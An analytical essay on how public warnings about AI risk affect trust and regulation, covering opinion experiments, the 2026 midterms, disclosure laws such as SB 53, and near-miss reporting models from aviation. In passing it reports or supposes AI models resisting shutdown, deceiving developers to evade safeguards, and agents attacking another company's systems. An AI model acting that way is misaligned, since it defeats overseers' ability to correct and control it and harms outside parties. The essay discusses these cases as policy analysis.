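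People's stated reasons for distrusting AI don't show whether open talk about risk makes them more hostile either. Civiqs' *Public Perceptions of AI* (2025), a survey of more than 10,000 Americans, found that two thirds did not trust AI to be safe. The main reasons they gave, in their own words, were that it produces inaccurate information, that bad actors can misuse it, and that it is not under enough control. People could learn the first of these by using a chatbot themselves. Axios suggested that many people had seen what social media did to children and assumed AI would be worse.

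Opposition to data centers shows how hard it is to infer a cause from such answers. The Algorithmic Bridge's *How America Turned Against AI According to the Poll Data* reports that electricity prices were the concern voters cited most often, at 45%. But Platformer (2026) considered fear for jobs a primary anxiety behind the opposition. A homeowner worried about work might well complain about the power bill at a zoning meeting, because the zoning board can act on a data center but not on the job market.

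Hostility can also make warnings spread. Jacob Coxon's resignation post in September 2026 drew more than 100 million views. Fortune (2026) noted that people more senior than him had said much the same thing at least four times since 2023, and attributed the difference to the post's reach and the political mood. If angry audiences share warnings more, warnings and hostility will rise together even if the warnings change nobody's mind. Researchers can avoid this problem by randomly choosing who sees a warning in an experiment.

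### Fear, trust and restrictions

Baker and Amodei were partly arguing about different things. If Anthropic announced that one of its models had resisted shutdown in a test, one reader might become more worried about AI, trust Anthropic more for admitting it, and want a law requiring such tests. Another might be no more worried than before but decide the company is reckless. Polls on AI's "favorability" can fail to distinguish these reactions.

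Public worry, distrust and support for regulation give a developer different reasons to speak or stay silent. Worried people may use AI less. Distrustful people will discount the company's next statement, even a reassuring one. Restrictions can cost a company money, but Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, wants some of them, so he might count a rise in support for regulation as a success. Researchers can measure these reactions separately. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025), for example, distinguished trust in AI systems from trust in their developers, partly by asking whether the developers put safety over profits.

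### What frightening messages do

The largest of these experiments is a University of Zurich paper, *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025). Hoes and Gilardi tested the complaint that talk of extinction distracts people from problems such as bias, misinformation and job losses, using three online studies in 2024 with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing.

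The table shows the effect of the headlines about existential risk, in points on each scale. The adjusted p-value is roughly the chance of seeing a difference at least that large if the headlines had no effect, after accounting for how many tests the researchers ran.

| What participants rated | Scale | Study | Effect | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1–5 | 1 | +0.28 | Under 0.01 |
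| | 1–5 | 3 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 1–10 | 3 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1–5 | 1 | +0.18 | Under 0.01 |
| | 1–5 | 3 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 1–10 | 3 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| How serious immediate harms would be | 1–10 | 2 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 1–10 | 3 | +0.11 | 0.67 |
| How likely immediate harms are | 1–10 | 2 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | 1–10 | 3 | +0.07 | 0.71 |

The headlines made people somewhat more worried about existential risk, by about a quarter of a point out of five. They didn't consistently reduce concern about immediate harms. The only drop that suggested distraction, 0.42 points in Study 2, didn't appear in the larger Study 3. A developer's warnings about catastrophe therefore probably don't divert attention from job losses, contrary to what some critics suspect. If worries add up in this way, a developer also can't expect to calm people about extinction by talking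 about jobs. But none of the ratings measured trust in AI companies, and the participants read news headlines rather than a company's own statement.

Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, came a little closer to measuring anger at developers. They tested whether describing AI in human terms changes people's views and found little or no immediate effect. To check that reading could change opinions at all, they gave a separate group excerpts from three articles about severe dangers. The 97 people in this group whose answers counted came away with a worse view of AI's effect on society and less faith in safety testing. The results were about 147,000 times more likely if their view of AI's effect on society had shifted than if it hadn't. For safety testing, the ratio was about 37.

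The same readers did not clearly blame developers more. Before and after reading, they ranked the user, the developer and the AI system by how responsible each was for harm the system caused. The results were about three times more likely if their view of the developer's responsibility hadn't changed than if it had, which is modest evidence that it stayed the same. This is encouraging for developers that want to speak openly, though blame for a particular accident isn't the same as trust in a company. Hou and colleagues had no comparison group for this part of the study, and they used different accident scenarios before and after.

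A live audience reacted in a similar way. In March 2026 Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book he co-wrote, and a moderator then raised counterarguments. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compared the survey answers 89 people gave before and after the event. Their average estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, if companies proceeded largely unimpeded, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%.

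Newcomers changed their minds most. Among the 15 who had heard only a little about the subject, the average estimate rose by 12 points and nobody's fell. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimates, and two lowered them. This suggests that warnings persuade people less as they become familiar with them, but these people had chosen to attend a talk about extinction, and some may have felt pressure to agree with the speaker. Soares also helped write the study. The survey asked about the danger and whether reducing it should be a global priority, but not whom the audience trusted or which rules they wanted.

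### Which warnings lead to action

Worry doesn't necessarily lead people to act. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, asked 1,063 Americans which messages would make them most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. They tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes. Each person answered 15 questions, each time picking the most and least compelling of four randomly chosen messages.

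Messages about jobs did best on average, followed by those about children. Existential risk came last overall, and last or second to last in most demographic groups. Trippenbach and colleagues suggest this is because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and struggle to relate to a danger nobody has experienced. They acknowledge they haven't tested these explanations for AI.

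If the ranking is right, a developer that fears new restrictions has more reason to say less about jobs than about extinction. That would fit Altman's calmer tone about jobs in spring 2026 better than the idea that developers will first suppress the most frightening warnings. But the method only ranks messages against one another, so one theme would come first even if none of the 18 messages had any effect. The researchers had no comparison group that saw no messages, and they didn't check whether anyone signed a petition. In focus groups, people who cared deeply about jobs rarely connected their own job with politics and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

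Trippenbach and colleagues also have an agenda, since they want campaigners to mobilize the public for stronger AI rules. Their study is from October 2025, almost a year before Coxon's resignation led to an outcry in Congress. Extinction may be a more effective theme now that insiders have publicly warned of it and put their careers at risk.

### When the speaker has something to admit

The messages in these experiments didn't come from a company admitting its own product was dangerous. Closer evidence comes from people who admit using AI in their work. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) summarizes 13 experiments with more than 3,000 participants, in which admitting AI use lowered trust even among participants who already suspected it. Gentler wording, such as saying AI had only proofread the text, didn't prevent the loss. But trust fell further when someone else exposed the AI use, according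 to the University of Arizona's *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*.

Admitting that you used a chatbot is different from admitting that you built a dangerous one, but the comparison between admission and exposure still gives some support to the disclosure model's assumption that people punish concealment.

Research on companies in crisis supports the same conclusion. *Stealing Thunder* (Arpan and Roskos-Ewoldsen, 2005) found that people judged an organization more credible when it revealed its own problem than when another party revealed it first. Like the comparison in Arizona, this shows that confessing is better than getting caught, but not that it is better than keeping a secret forever. Amodei's claim that honesty doesn't reduce credibility is therefore most plausible for dangers that the public already suspects or will soon hear about from someone else.

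*Don't Let an AI Failure Harm Your Brand* (De Freitas, 2025) reports that when an AI product fails, people blame the company more if it had overstated what the product could do. De Freitas also found that one failure lowers people's trust in other AI systems, so competitors have a stake in what each developer says. Anthropic's warnings could earn it a reputation for honesty while making people wary of every developer's models. For that reason, Baker's request that Amodei advocate for "his own industry" makes sense even if candor is good for Anthropic.

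Developers might also worry that admitting how little they know will make them look incompetent. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles et al., 2020) tested this fear in five experiments with 5,780 people, including one on the BBC News website. Participants noticed the uncertainty, but their trust in the numbers and the source fell only slightly, and mostly when the uncertainty was expressed in words rather than as a numerical range. By that standard, Amodei's estimate of a 10% to 25% chance of catastrophe should reduce trust in him less than a vague statement that nobody knows.

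The comparison is imperfect because the experiments concerned facts about subjects such as migration and global warming. A range for unemployment comes from a survey with a known margin of error, while a range for an AI catastrophe is the judgment of one person who sells AI.

### Do people panic?

Officials often withhold warnings because they expect panic, as the Phillips inquiry found in the case of British beef. Sociologists who study disasters have mostly found this expectation wrong. Clarke (2002), in *Panic: Myth or Reality?*, drew on about fifty years of research and concluded that people in fires, earthquakes and other emergencies rarely panic and often help strangers. The families who left their homes near Three Mile Island weren't necessarily panicking, because leaving for a few days was a reasonable precaution after hearing conflicting accounts of a damaged reactor.

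This research weakens the case for keeping a danger secret to prevent panic. It is less relevant to Baker's worry about losing business and American leadership. If voters calmly read about AI for a month and then ban a data center, the developer loses the data center even though nobody panicked.

Average reactions also can't rule out a dangerous response from a few people. The man charged with attacking Altman's home had a manifesto about extinction. An experiment with 10,000 participants would probably miss an effect that turned one reader in ten million violent. Such an effect would be a good reason to choose words carefully and avoid suggesting that violence could help, but it wouldn't justify telling everyone else that the risk is small.

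### Years of warnings

Hardly anyone hears only one warning about AI, and the experiments reveal little about what years of them do. Suppose a person reads a batch of alarming headlines every month, and each batch raises worry by 0.25 points on a five-point scale. If a share k of the accumulated effect survives from one month to the next, worry eventually settles above its starting level by:

0.25 / (1 − k)

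If 20% of the effect survives, the total is about 0.3 points, barely more than the effect of a single batch. If 90% survives, it is 2.5 points, more than half the length of the scale. Hoes and Gilardi measured reactions to only one set of headlines, so their results fit either case. Hou and colleagues cautioned that small effects could build up with repeated exposure. Repetition could also weaken the effect if people stop listening to forecasts that keep failing to come true.

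The comparison groups had also been exposed to these warnings before the experiments. By 2024, when the Zurich studies took place, participants who were given no headlines to read could already have seen the extinction statement, heard Altman interviewed and watched *The Terminator*. The experiments therefore estimate the effect of one more warning, which is useful to an executive deciding whether to give another speech. They can't show how Americans would feel about AI if its developers had never warned them.

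If developers had stayed silent, the public would still have heard warnings from academics, journalists and former employees. A better test of Baker's complaint would compare people who hear about a risk from the developer with people who hear about it from a critic while the developer says nothing. Researchers would follow both groups for months and ask separately how worried they were, whether they trusted the company and which restrictions they supported.

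## Can laws keep developers candid when the public is hostile?

An executive who decides that warnings are bad for business can stop giving them in speeches, but can't lawfully skip a report that a statute requires. California, New York and the European Union have each adopted rules that make developers publish or report information about catastrophic risk. Americans' anger at AI companies had little to do with those rules. Angry Americans have mostly tried to block data centers and punish politicians who seem too close to the industry.

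### What voters got for their anger

Data centers lost 40 of 41 ballot measures in the midterm elections of November 3, 2026 (Stanciuc, 2026, *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes*). *Voters overwhelmingly reject data centers in local referenda* (Miller, 2026) quotes a count of nearly 40 measures in ten states, with the industry's only win in Harwood, North Dakota. In an advisory vote, nearly 80% of voters in Joliet, Illinois, opposed letting the city council approve data centers for AI. Voters raised concerns about energy bills, land use and local control (Betz, 2026, *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message*). These measures affect where companies can build, but they don't require developers to publish test results.

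In a national poll that Miller cites, more than half of midterm voters called AI and data centers a major or crucial factor in their vote. But those voters may say the same about several other issues, and Smith's *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (2026) says AI was rarely the headline issue in the campaign.

Congress also paid more attention to electricity than to disclosure. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that committees had approved 11 AI bills by September 17, but none had reached the House floor. One of them would have required developers of advanced AI to report incidents and submit to outside audits. On September 16, the House passed a bill directing state regulators to consider making data centers pay for all the new power they need. *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (News From The States, 2026) called a measure on AI's electricity costs "relatively toothless"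 and the only action Congress could plausibly take before the election.

AI super PACs, which can raise and spend unlimited money on elections, spent $79 million on races for 68 congressional seats. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) describes two rival networks. Leading the Future, whose major donors include OpenAI president Greg Brockman, favors light regulation under one national law that would replace state laws. Public First favors stricter rules and counts Anthropic as a major backer.

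The biggest fight between Leading the Future and Public First was over Alex Bores, who co-wrote New York's RAISE Act, a disclosure law. In a June primary for the US House, Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, so the result doesn't show that voters disliked the law. Still, the race showed state legislators that writing such a law can bring millions of dollars of advertising against them.

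In November, Darline Graham, a Republican whose opponent called her "Data Center Darline", lost a Senate race in South Carolina. Leading the Future had spent more on backing her than on any other competitive race. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, found that candidates backed by AI and cryptocurrency groups had lost nine of the 12 competitive races called by the next morning. The groups had spent $74.7 million on the nine they lost, but more than $64 million of that was cryptocurrency money in Ohio, so little can be concluded about AI from the total. Groups that wanted stricter AI rules also backed losing candidates. One of them, Public First, had spent $960,000 in a primary on an Alabama Republican who went on to lose.

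*AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that AI groups changed their tactics as they met opposition from both parties. In October, Sam Altman said AI money in politics was clearly not working.

The election could still make developers more candid, because Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January. Senator Ed Markey said technology executives would need to "plant new forests for all of the subpoenas". A subpoena can force a company to hand over forecasts and test results that nobody outside it has seen, which would raise the expected penalty for silence. But Smith reports that technology shares lost $2.5 trillion in value in the days after the vote, and executives who watched that happen might be less willing to alarm people.

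### What developers have to disclose

California's governor signed SB 53 in September 2025, before the surge of opposition to data centers and without any AI disaster to prompt it. That counts against the prediction that rules more often follow the exposure of a danger than a warning about it. But the law is modest. It mostly requires developers to describe and follow their own precautions, and it sets no limit on how dangerous a model can be.

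The law covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and its strictest requirements apply to developers with over $500 million in annual revenue. These companies must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. When they release a new model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessment for it. They may redact trade secrets and details that would endanger security, but must describe what kind of information they removed and why.

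SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about the catastrophic risk from a developer's models. It exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, so the ban can apply more easily to a false account of a test than to a sincere forecast that turns out wrong. It doesn't cover claims about jobs.

The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares SB 53 with New York's RAISE Act, with a similar bill that Illinois legislators passed in 2026, and with a draft federal law from June. Developers can use the European Union's voluntary code of practice to show that they comply with binding duties in its AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

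| Rule | Status in early December 2026 | Deadline for reporting a serious incident | Largest fines |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | 72 hours | $3 million for repeat violations |
| EU code and AI Act | Duties since August 2025, fines possible since August 2026 | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
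| Federal draft of June 2026 | Not law | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | $1 million per day |

Regulators may learn more than they did before, but much of this information never reaches the public. California exempts incident reports from public records requests. Under the European code, developers send their full framework and model reports to the EU's AI Office and publish summaries only where that helps to reduce risk. The amplification framework suggested that frank discussion would move to restricted audiences in hostile times, and these rules provide such audiences by design.

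The definition of an incident also leaves large gaps. In California, a loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or injury, or if the model deceived its developer to get around safeguards in a way that shows a higher risk of catastrophe. OpenAI's agents hurt nobody when they attacked Hugging Face, so OpenAI probably didn't have to report the attack. The federal draft wouldn't require harm, but it leaves out deceptive models. A law that combined the two definitions would cover far more near misses.

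Developers helped shape these rules. In July 2025 Anthropic proposed that large developers publish their safety frameworks and that the law forbid lying about whether they follow them. It later endorsed SB 53. OpenAI asked California's governor that August to treat companies as compliant if they had signed the European code or a safety agreement with a federal agency. Anthropic already had a published framework, so following its proposal would have taken it less work than a competitor without one, though a company that planned to mislead people would be unlikely to ask for a ban on lying.

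### Attempts to override the states

In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge such laws in court, but an executive order can't repeal them.

The June 2026 draft, by Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, was narrower. It would have blocked for three years state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. The Future of Privacy Forum thought it would affect the California, New York and Illinois measures most. A safety group complained that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The forum lists frameworks, incident reports and audits among the draft's requirements, but nothing like California's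 ban on misleading statements. Overriding SB 53 on those terms could leave executives freer to reassure people about dangers they privately took seriously.

In July, Trahan and Obernolte introduced a revised version of these provisions as the FRONTIER Act. They had narrowed the override of state laws after seven weeks of comments, and Public Knowledge, an advocacy group, moved from opposition to support, according to a statement carried by Capitol Releases. PRIA, a service that tracks legislation, says the bill would still stop states from creating new transparency, audit and incident-reporting duties for catastrophic risk, but would let them enforce general laws. By early December, Congress had not overridden the state laws. Smith expected the patchwork of state laws to outlast the midterms but thought a federal standard had become possible.

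### Does punishing false statements reward silence?

Critics of the ban on misleading statements worry that it will make developers say less. Suppose an executive believes her company's next model has a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe and wants to say so on a podcast. The company's lawyers think there is a 1% chance that the state will sue if she does, which would cost $5 million in fines and legal fees. Speaking then has an expected cost of $50,000, which is trivial for a company with $500 million in revenue. But avoiding the subject costs nothing, so the lawyers will still advise it unless the company gains something from the interview.

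The exemption for good faith helps less than it seems to. A company that made a sincere forecast should win in court, but it might first have to hand over years of internal messages to prove that it was sincere.

When the public is hostile, an elected attorney general enforcing the ban could win votes by suing an AI company for being too reassuring, but probably not for being too gloomy. That discourages companies from understating risks, which is the law's purpose, but it also discourages honest revisions. A developer with good new evidence that a danger is smaller than it thought would have reason to withhold it, just as some of the biologists in 1978 wanted to wait for the controversy to pass.

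Defenders of the law reply that developers can't stay silent altogether, because they have to publish a framework and a risk assessment for each new model, and it is illegal to leave out the risks or lie about them. This is a good answer for official documents, but most people hear about AI through podcasts, essays and interviews, and a developer could comply fully with the law while its executives stopped talking about catastrophe there.

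Whether laws can keep developers candid also depends on how much detail regulators demand. A developer could write only that it had assessed its model and found the risk acceptable, which would be hard to disprove and almost useless to readers. A vague framework is harder to violate than a precise one, so the penalties give lawyers a reason to remove numbers and deadlines. Auditors could object to empty reports if they had access to the evidence. Under the June draft, large developers would have to show licensed auditors unredacted material every six months, and the auditors would report any weaknesses and any limits on what they had examined.

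There is little sign so far that SB 53 has silenced the most outspoken executives. Dario Amodei published long warnings in January, September and November 2026, all after the law took effect, and Altman expressed more alarm in public during the year. Other executives may have declined interviews on their lawyers' advice, but there is no way to count those cases.

### Publishing numbers after Bhopal

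An older disclosure law required companies to publish numbers instead of descriptions. In December 1984, a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, leaked poisonous gas and killed thousands of people. The plant belonged to a subsidiary of the American company Union Carbide. The following August, a leak at a Union Carbide plant in West Virginia sent more than 100 people to hospital. Congress responded in 1986 by creating the Toxics Release Inventory, which required factories to report each year how many pounds of each listed chemical they released. The government put the figures in a public database, but the law did not limit the releases.

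Publicity alone seems to have had some effect. The economist James Hamilton found that companies that had reported releases lost an average of $4.1 million in stock market value on the day the first figures came out in June 1989. Shameek Konar and Mark Cohen later found that the companies whose shares fell most then cut their emissions more than others in their industries. Reported releases of the original chemicals fell by almost half between 1988 and 1999.

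Actual pollution probably fell by less than reported. Factories can stop reporting a chemical once they use less than a threshold amount, and Lori Bennear estimated that this could explain up to 40% of the apparent decline in Massachusetts. Scott de Marchi and Hamilton found that the large drops companies reported for lead and nitric acid did not match readings from air monitors. The inventory was a better measure of candor when its reports could be checked against such readings.

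A public inventory for AI could also lead people to blame the wrong companies. Suppose one developer runs 1,000 tests on its model and finds 20 dangerous failures, while another runs 100 tests and finds five. The first reports four times as many failures, even though its failure rate is 2% and the second's is 5%. An angry public that saw only the totals would blame the more careful company, and that company's managers would learn to test less. To prevent this, the inventory's rules would have to specify which tests every developer runs and how often.

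Layoffs would be easier to count. The June draft would make employers give 60 days' notice when AI was a "substantial factor" in a mass layoff and estimate the share of job losses it caused. Connecticut has already passed a law requiring employers that give notice of mass layoffs to tell the state whether the layoffs are related to AI. Rules like these would have required Etsy, which said its cuts weren't driven by AI, to say directly whether AI played a role. But employers could avoid the estimate by denying that AI was a substantial factor, and there is nothing like an air monitor to check that denial against.

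### What AI workers keep to themselves

Employees are often the only people who could contradict a developer. In a survey by Movchan Agency, 82% of AI workers said they had kept quiet about a concern in an internal meeting because raising it felt professionally risky, and 54% had done so more than once. *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that, of those asked why they stayed silent, 42% feared being blacklisted by the industry and 40% feared losing company shares. Both fears are about careers or money, not public anger at AI.

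The question behind the headline figure covered concerns about safety, capability or accuracy, so a worker who doubted a claim in a sales presentation counts the same as one who thought a model might escape control. Nearly a quarter of the workers said their companies overstated what AI could do, which suggests that some of them were keeping quiet about exaggerated claims rather than hidden dangers.

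The results also depend on who counts as an AI worker. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) designed its own survey of insiders with several checks that respondents work in the industry, including questions about trivial details that only people in the industry would know.

Workers had such concerns before the backlash of 2026. *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought* (Perrigo, 2024) described a government-commissioned report that found significant worries among staff at leading developers. Two months later, Vox reported that OpenAI had threatened to take vested shares from departing employees who wouldn't promise not to criticize it. OpenAI then dropped the threat.

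Silence matters most when few people know about a danger. If each person who knows independently has an 80% chance of saying nothing, the chance that nobody speaks is 64% with two people but about 1% with 20. In practice their decisions aren't independent, because the same fears affect all of them, so the chance that all 20 stay silent is higher than 1%.

SB 53 bars developers from retaliating against employees who report a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe, and it requires large developers to give them an anonymous way to report it internally. But it protects only employees whose work involves managing serious safety risks, and only when they report to managers, colleagues with authority to investigate, or government officials. It doesn't protect anyone who posts a warning online, as Jacob Coxon did. The law also does little about blacklisting, because a worker can rarely prove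 why another company didn't hire him.

### Reporting near misses in confidence

Aviation dealt with a similar fear by keeping secret who filed reports. On December 1, 1974, a TWA flight approaching Washington hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people aboard. Six weeks earlier, a United crew had misread the same approach instructions and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's pilots.

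In 1975 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a system for reporting such near misses. Pilots distrusted it because the FAA could fine them or suspend their licenses. In 1976 NASA, which could not punish pilots, began collecting the reports instead. Its staff remove names and identifying details before sharing what they learn. The FAA generally waives penalties for pilots who report an accidental violation within ten days, but the protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents.

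Pilots, controllers and others now send NASA roughly 100,000 reports a year. It is hard to say how many accidents this has prevented, because aircraft and training improved too, and voluntary reports can't show how common a problem is. The evidence that protection makes people report more is better. After Denmark passed a law in 2001 that protected people who reported aviation incidents, its air traffic controllers filed 980 reports in a year, up from 15 the year before.

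This design suits near misses with AI agents better than a public inventory does. If one company's model resists shutdown, its competitors' models may too, just as two airlines may misread the same instructions. An engineer is also more likely to describe her own mistake if it won't end her career or appear on the news. But protection should go to the people who report, not to their employers. If reporting an incident gave a developer immunity, it could use the system to hide its failures.

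A public inventory suits harms that are frequent and easy to measure, such as a data center's use of water and electricity, layoffs, or the rate at which a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice. Residents and customers can act on those numbers. Details of how a model could help someone make a weapon should go only to officials who can fix the problem. Neither a public inventory nor confidential reports to officials suit a forecast that AI has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, because there is nothing to count and no incident to report. The public depends instead on audits of how companies reached their forecasts and on subpoenas for what executives wrote privately.

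Confidential reporting would be harder to run for AI than for aviation. NASA can keep a pilot anonymous among hundreds of thousands, but so few companies build the most capable models that even a short description of an incident might identify the developer. A distrustful public could also mistake confidentiality for a cover-up, so it matters who receives the reports. Under the FRONTIER Act, developers would report incidents to a new official in the Commerce Department, which also promotes American industry. The Atomic Energy Commission also promoted the technology it oversaw, and it hid its accident study. An agency that neither promotes AI nor punishes the people who report AI failures would be closer to the aviation system that persuaded pilots to come forward.
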